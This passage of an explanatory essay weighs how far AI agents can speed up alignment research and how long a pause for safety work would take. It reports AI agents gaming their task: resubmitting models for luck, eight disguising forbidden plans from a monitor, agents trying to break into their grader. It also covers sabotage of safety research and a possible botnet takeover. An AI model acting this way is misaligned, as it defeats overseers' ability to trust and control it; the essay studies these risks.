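But the test was much harder for the people, because they couldn't try an idea, look at the result and improve it. The agents could, and their score is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which somewhat overstates their performance because the evaluations are noisy. The size of the agents' lead also depends on the comparison. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%. But Anthropic also says that Claude's best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues add that researchers at the leading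 AI companies might have produced stronger ideas, and they don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents didn't seem to need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start. If that held for other safety research, one fewer decision would have to be made at human speed.

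#### What the agents didn't have to do

Before the agents started, people had done some of the hardest work by choosing the ten failures, building several benchmarks for each and checking that the benchmarks measured the right thing. This preparation was essential because improvements didn't generalise when agents optimised a single benchmark. No such benchmarks exist for failures that nobody has noticed.

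The agents also got quick feedback. Each attempt needed only half an hour of training and a fixed test, so the agents could make around 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues worry that research on subtler failures will need many long runs, so alignment could improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. They suggest training AI systems to predict whether a method will work before anyone tries it, so that only the best ideas get long runs. They didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real model might go through afterwards.

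The test is good evidence that AI can greatly speed up work on known, measurable failures. It doesn't measure the speed-up for safety research as a whole, and a tenfold speed-up for everything except the steps that move at human speed is still a guess.

### Results that look right but aren't

Automated safety research could finish on time and still be wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The plan could fail because the AI sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution, in which case people would at least know they had failed. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a third possibility, that the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. The developer would then train the next system, wrongly believing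 it was safe.

This could happen even if the AI has no bad intent. Suppose a conclusion about safety depends on 100 separate findings, each with a 99% chance of being right. If errors occur independently, the chance that all 100 are right is 37%. Asking more copies of the same system to check the findings may not help much, because they are likely to miss the same errors.

Mistakes are harder to detect in safety research than in capability research. A faulty training algorithm produces a worse model, so the developer soon notices and tries again. A faulty argument that a model is safe might cause no visible problem until the model is powerful enough to do serious damage, and by then it may be too late to try again. This gives automated capability research an advantage that extra effort on safety might not remove.

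Some safety research is easier to check than the rest. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates alignment research that experiments can test from conceptual work, such as reasoning about how a far more capable system would behave. In the subtitle of *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, he writes that "we have a real shot" but also that there are "a lot of ways we can fail". He hopes that safely automating the experimental part would help with the conceptual part, for instance by giving researchers better tools for detecting when an AI is deceiving them. The success of Chen and colleagues' agents is encouraging only for the experimental part.

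Checking also takes human time, and the amount grows with the output. The agents proposed 1,601 methods across all their runs. At two hours each, checking them would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work, although the agents spent no more than 48 hours on a typical run. Someone could check just the ten winning methods in a few days, which is enough when a trustworthy test picks the winners, but people would have to check all 1,601 if they had to judge the quality of each idea themselves.

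### When the researcher may be dangerous

AI systems able to do safety research might already be too dangerous to trust with it. Understanding how developers detect deception could help a system avoid detection, and the work requires access to code, chips and perhaps the next model's training data.

Carlsmith's essays on using AI for AI safety describe a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to overpower humanity despite people's countermeasures. He isn't sure that this stage will occur, or that it will last long if it does. If the sweet spot lasts until general AI arrives, the length of the science-first period is a good measure of the time available for automated safety research. If the sweet spot ends before AI can do all of a developer's research, most of the useful time comes before the science-first period starts.

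Amodei's fears support the earlier date. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they also tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Such a swarm wouldn't need to be superhuman at AI research, let alone be general AI.

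A developer could respond by limiting which tasks it gives to AI. Chen and colleagues consider their tasks comparatively safe to automate because fixed benchmarks measure whether a method works, so a persuasive but wrong argument wouldn't affect the score. Limiting AI to such tasks would mean going without its help on the hardest questions, where people need it most.

Another option is to give the work to a weaker model that the developer trusts more. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 is only two points below Opus 4.8 on the ECI (156 versus 158), and the early version had already received some training on alignment-related data.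 The result is therefore little evidence of whether a model could align a much more capable successor.

Monitoring is a third defence. An AI monitor found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 records, or 2.4%. Most cases involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of scoring higher by chance, but in eight the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best for a given failure came from cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning, but the company admits that future models may not. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A count of 39 would be much less reassuring if the agents were more capable and were trying to hide their cheating.

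### What fits into three months, one year and five years

#### Three months

Three months is enough to fix many measurable failures. One team of agents like those in the August test could work through about 45 failures in that time, at 48 hours per failure, and a developer could run many teams. The developer would probably run out of good benchmarks before the three months were over.

A developer could also make its own systems much more secure. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said the delay had helped the company reassign staff to monitoring and security work and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The number alone doesn't show how serious the issues were, or how many the company would have fixed anyway, but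 people and AI can do this work in weeks.

An outside evaluation would take up nearly the whole period. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic and published the findings in November. If software were improving at eight times the recent pace, it would advance as much in eleven weeks as it recently did in about 20 months. The evaluators would have to keep assessing new models to keep their findings current. Evaluators already working inside the company could start on the first day, which is a good reason to have them there before the period begins.

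Three months isn't enough to pass a new law in most countries, unless legislators treat the matter as an emergency. Governments would have to rely on powers they already had.

#### One year

In a year, a developer could write a proper safety case and have outsiders review it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic published an early report of this kind in October 2025, on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. It appeared five months after the release of Claude Opus 4, the main model it covered. At that rate, a developer could complete two reports a year. But if it trained a new model every three months, each report would cover a model it had already replaced. AI could write the reports faster, but the reviewers would then become the bottleneck.

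A simple law might also fit within a science-first period. California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, was introduced in January 2025 and signed that September. It took effect in January 2026, almost exactly a year after its introduction. However, the same senator had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the governor had vetoed it. Counting that first attempt, the law took nearly two years, and much of the debate had already taken place before SB 53 was introduced.

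The illustrative programme with a year of human-speed steps would miss this deadline by about five months, even at ten times the normal research speed. The version with three months of such steps would finish three months early.

#### Five years

Five years would be long enough to pass a major law. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024, though most of its obligations were due to apply later. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models that the original proposal hadn't covered. With AI research running several times as fast, a law that took as long to pass could need several such revisions.

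People could complete the illustrative programme in five years without AI help. With a tenfold speed-up, they could complete it three times, using what they learned each time. They could also watch AI systems at work for years before trusting them with more, and no quick test can replace that observation.

A five-year period would bring its own dangers. Even if only one company had automated researchers at the start, they would probably spread to many others, including some that took fewer precautions. The most likely causes of a long period also include a shortage of chips and low returns to research, so AI might do less for safety each year than it would in a shorter period.

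### How much time people have asked for

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that "an extra year or two" before AI models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to show the problems researchers needed to study. He considers current models a rich source of information about what can go wrong. By this argument, a year during the science-first period would help safety more than a year before it, because researchers would have better models to study and better assistants, though the models they studied would also be more dangerous.

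*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of frontier development. To limit self-improvement, Amodei suggests a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment.

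Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that a 14-day waiting period for each model generation is far too short. Even if Anthropic trains six more generations before it can no longer stop them, which he considers optimistic, the waiting periods would add up to only 84 days. Over the same six generations, waiting periods of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei asked for in September. But Amodei isn't willing to adopt the longer periods without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company in this position should delay unconditionally.

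Häggström's total measures only the delay. Anthropic's rule stops a new model from doing capability research but apparently allows safety research. If the model made safety research ten times as fast, researchers could do about 140 days' worth in each 14-day wait, without competing with capability teams for use of the model. Work that moves at human speed would benefit much less, because a board or a regulator would still get only 14 days with each model. Older models could also keep improving capabilities during the wait. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

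In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi supports independent audits of risk reports but doubts that the reports or tests could stop a company that wants to go ahead, and he thinks a company could easily game them. He also says that developers haven't given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, extra months of safety work would produce more evidence, but no one would have to act on it.

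Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), sorts plans by the level of political will, which largely determines how much time they allow. A strong international agreement might allow around ten years. If the United States government treated extra time for its companies as a top national security priority, they might get one to three years. A leading company acting alone could use only its lead over less cautious rivals, probably some months. In the worst of the four cases, the company isn't willing to use even that lead, and a small group of concerned employees has to do what it can. The illustrative programme would fit easily into the first case and might fit into the second, but a company acting alone would have to leave out most of the human-speed steps or complete them beforehand.

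A planning essay on Redwood Research's blog sets out what an imaginary developer called Magma should do. Its plan ends when there is a coordinated pause of more than about four months, or when AI has automated both AI development and safety work, so that the human technical staff can retire. Four months would be enough for a great deal of automated research, but not for most of the lawmaking or outside review described above.

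William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think people would still need time even if alignment were solved. They argue that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, and that people would have to quickly make a series of decisions that are hard to reverse, such as how to control new weapons and what rights to give digital minds. If a century of progress took five years, a law that took three years to pass would come after 60 years' worth of progress.

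MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave all of these decisions to AI systems known to be trustworthy, because some will come before such systems exist. They recommend starting some of the work now, while there is still time to do it at human speed.
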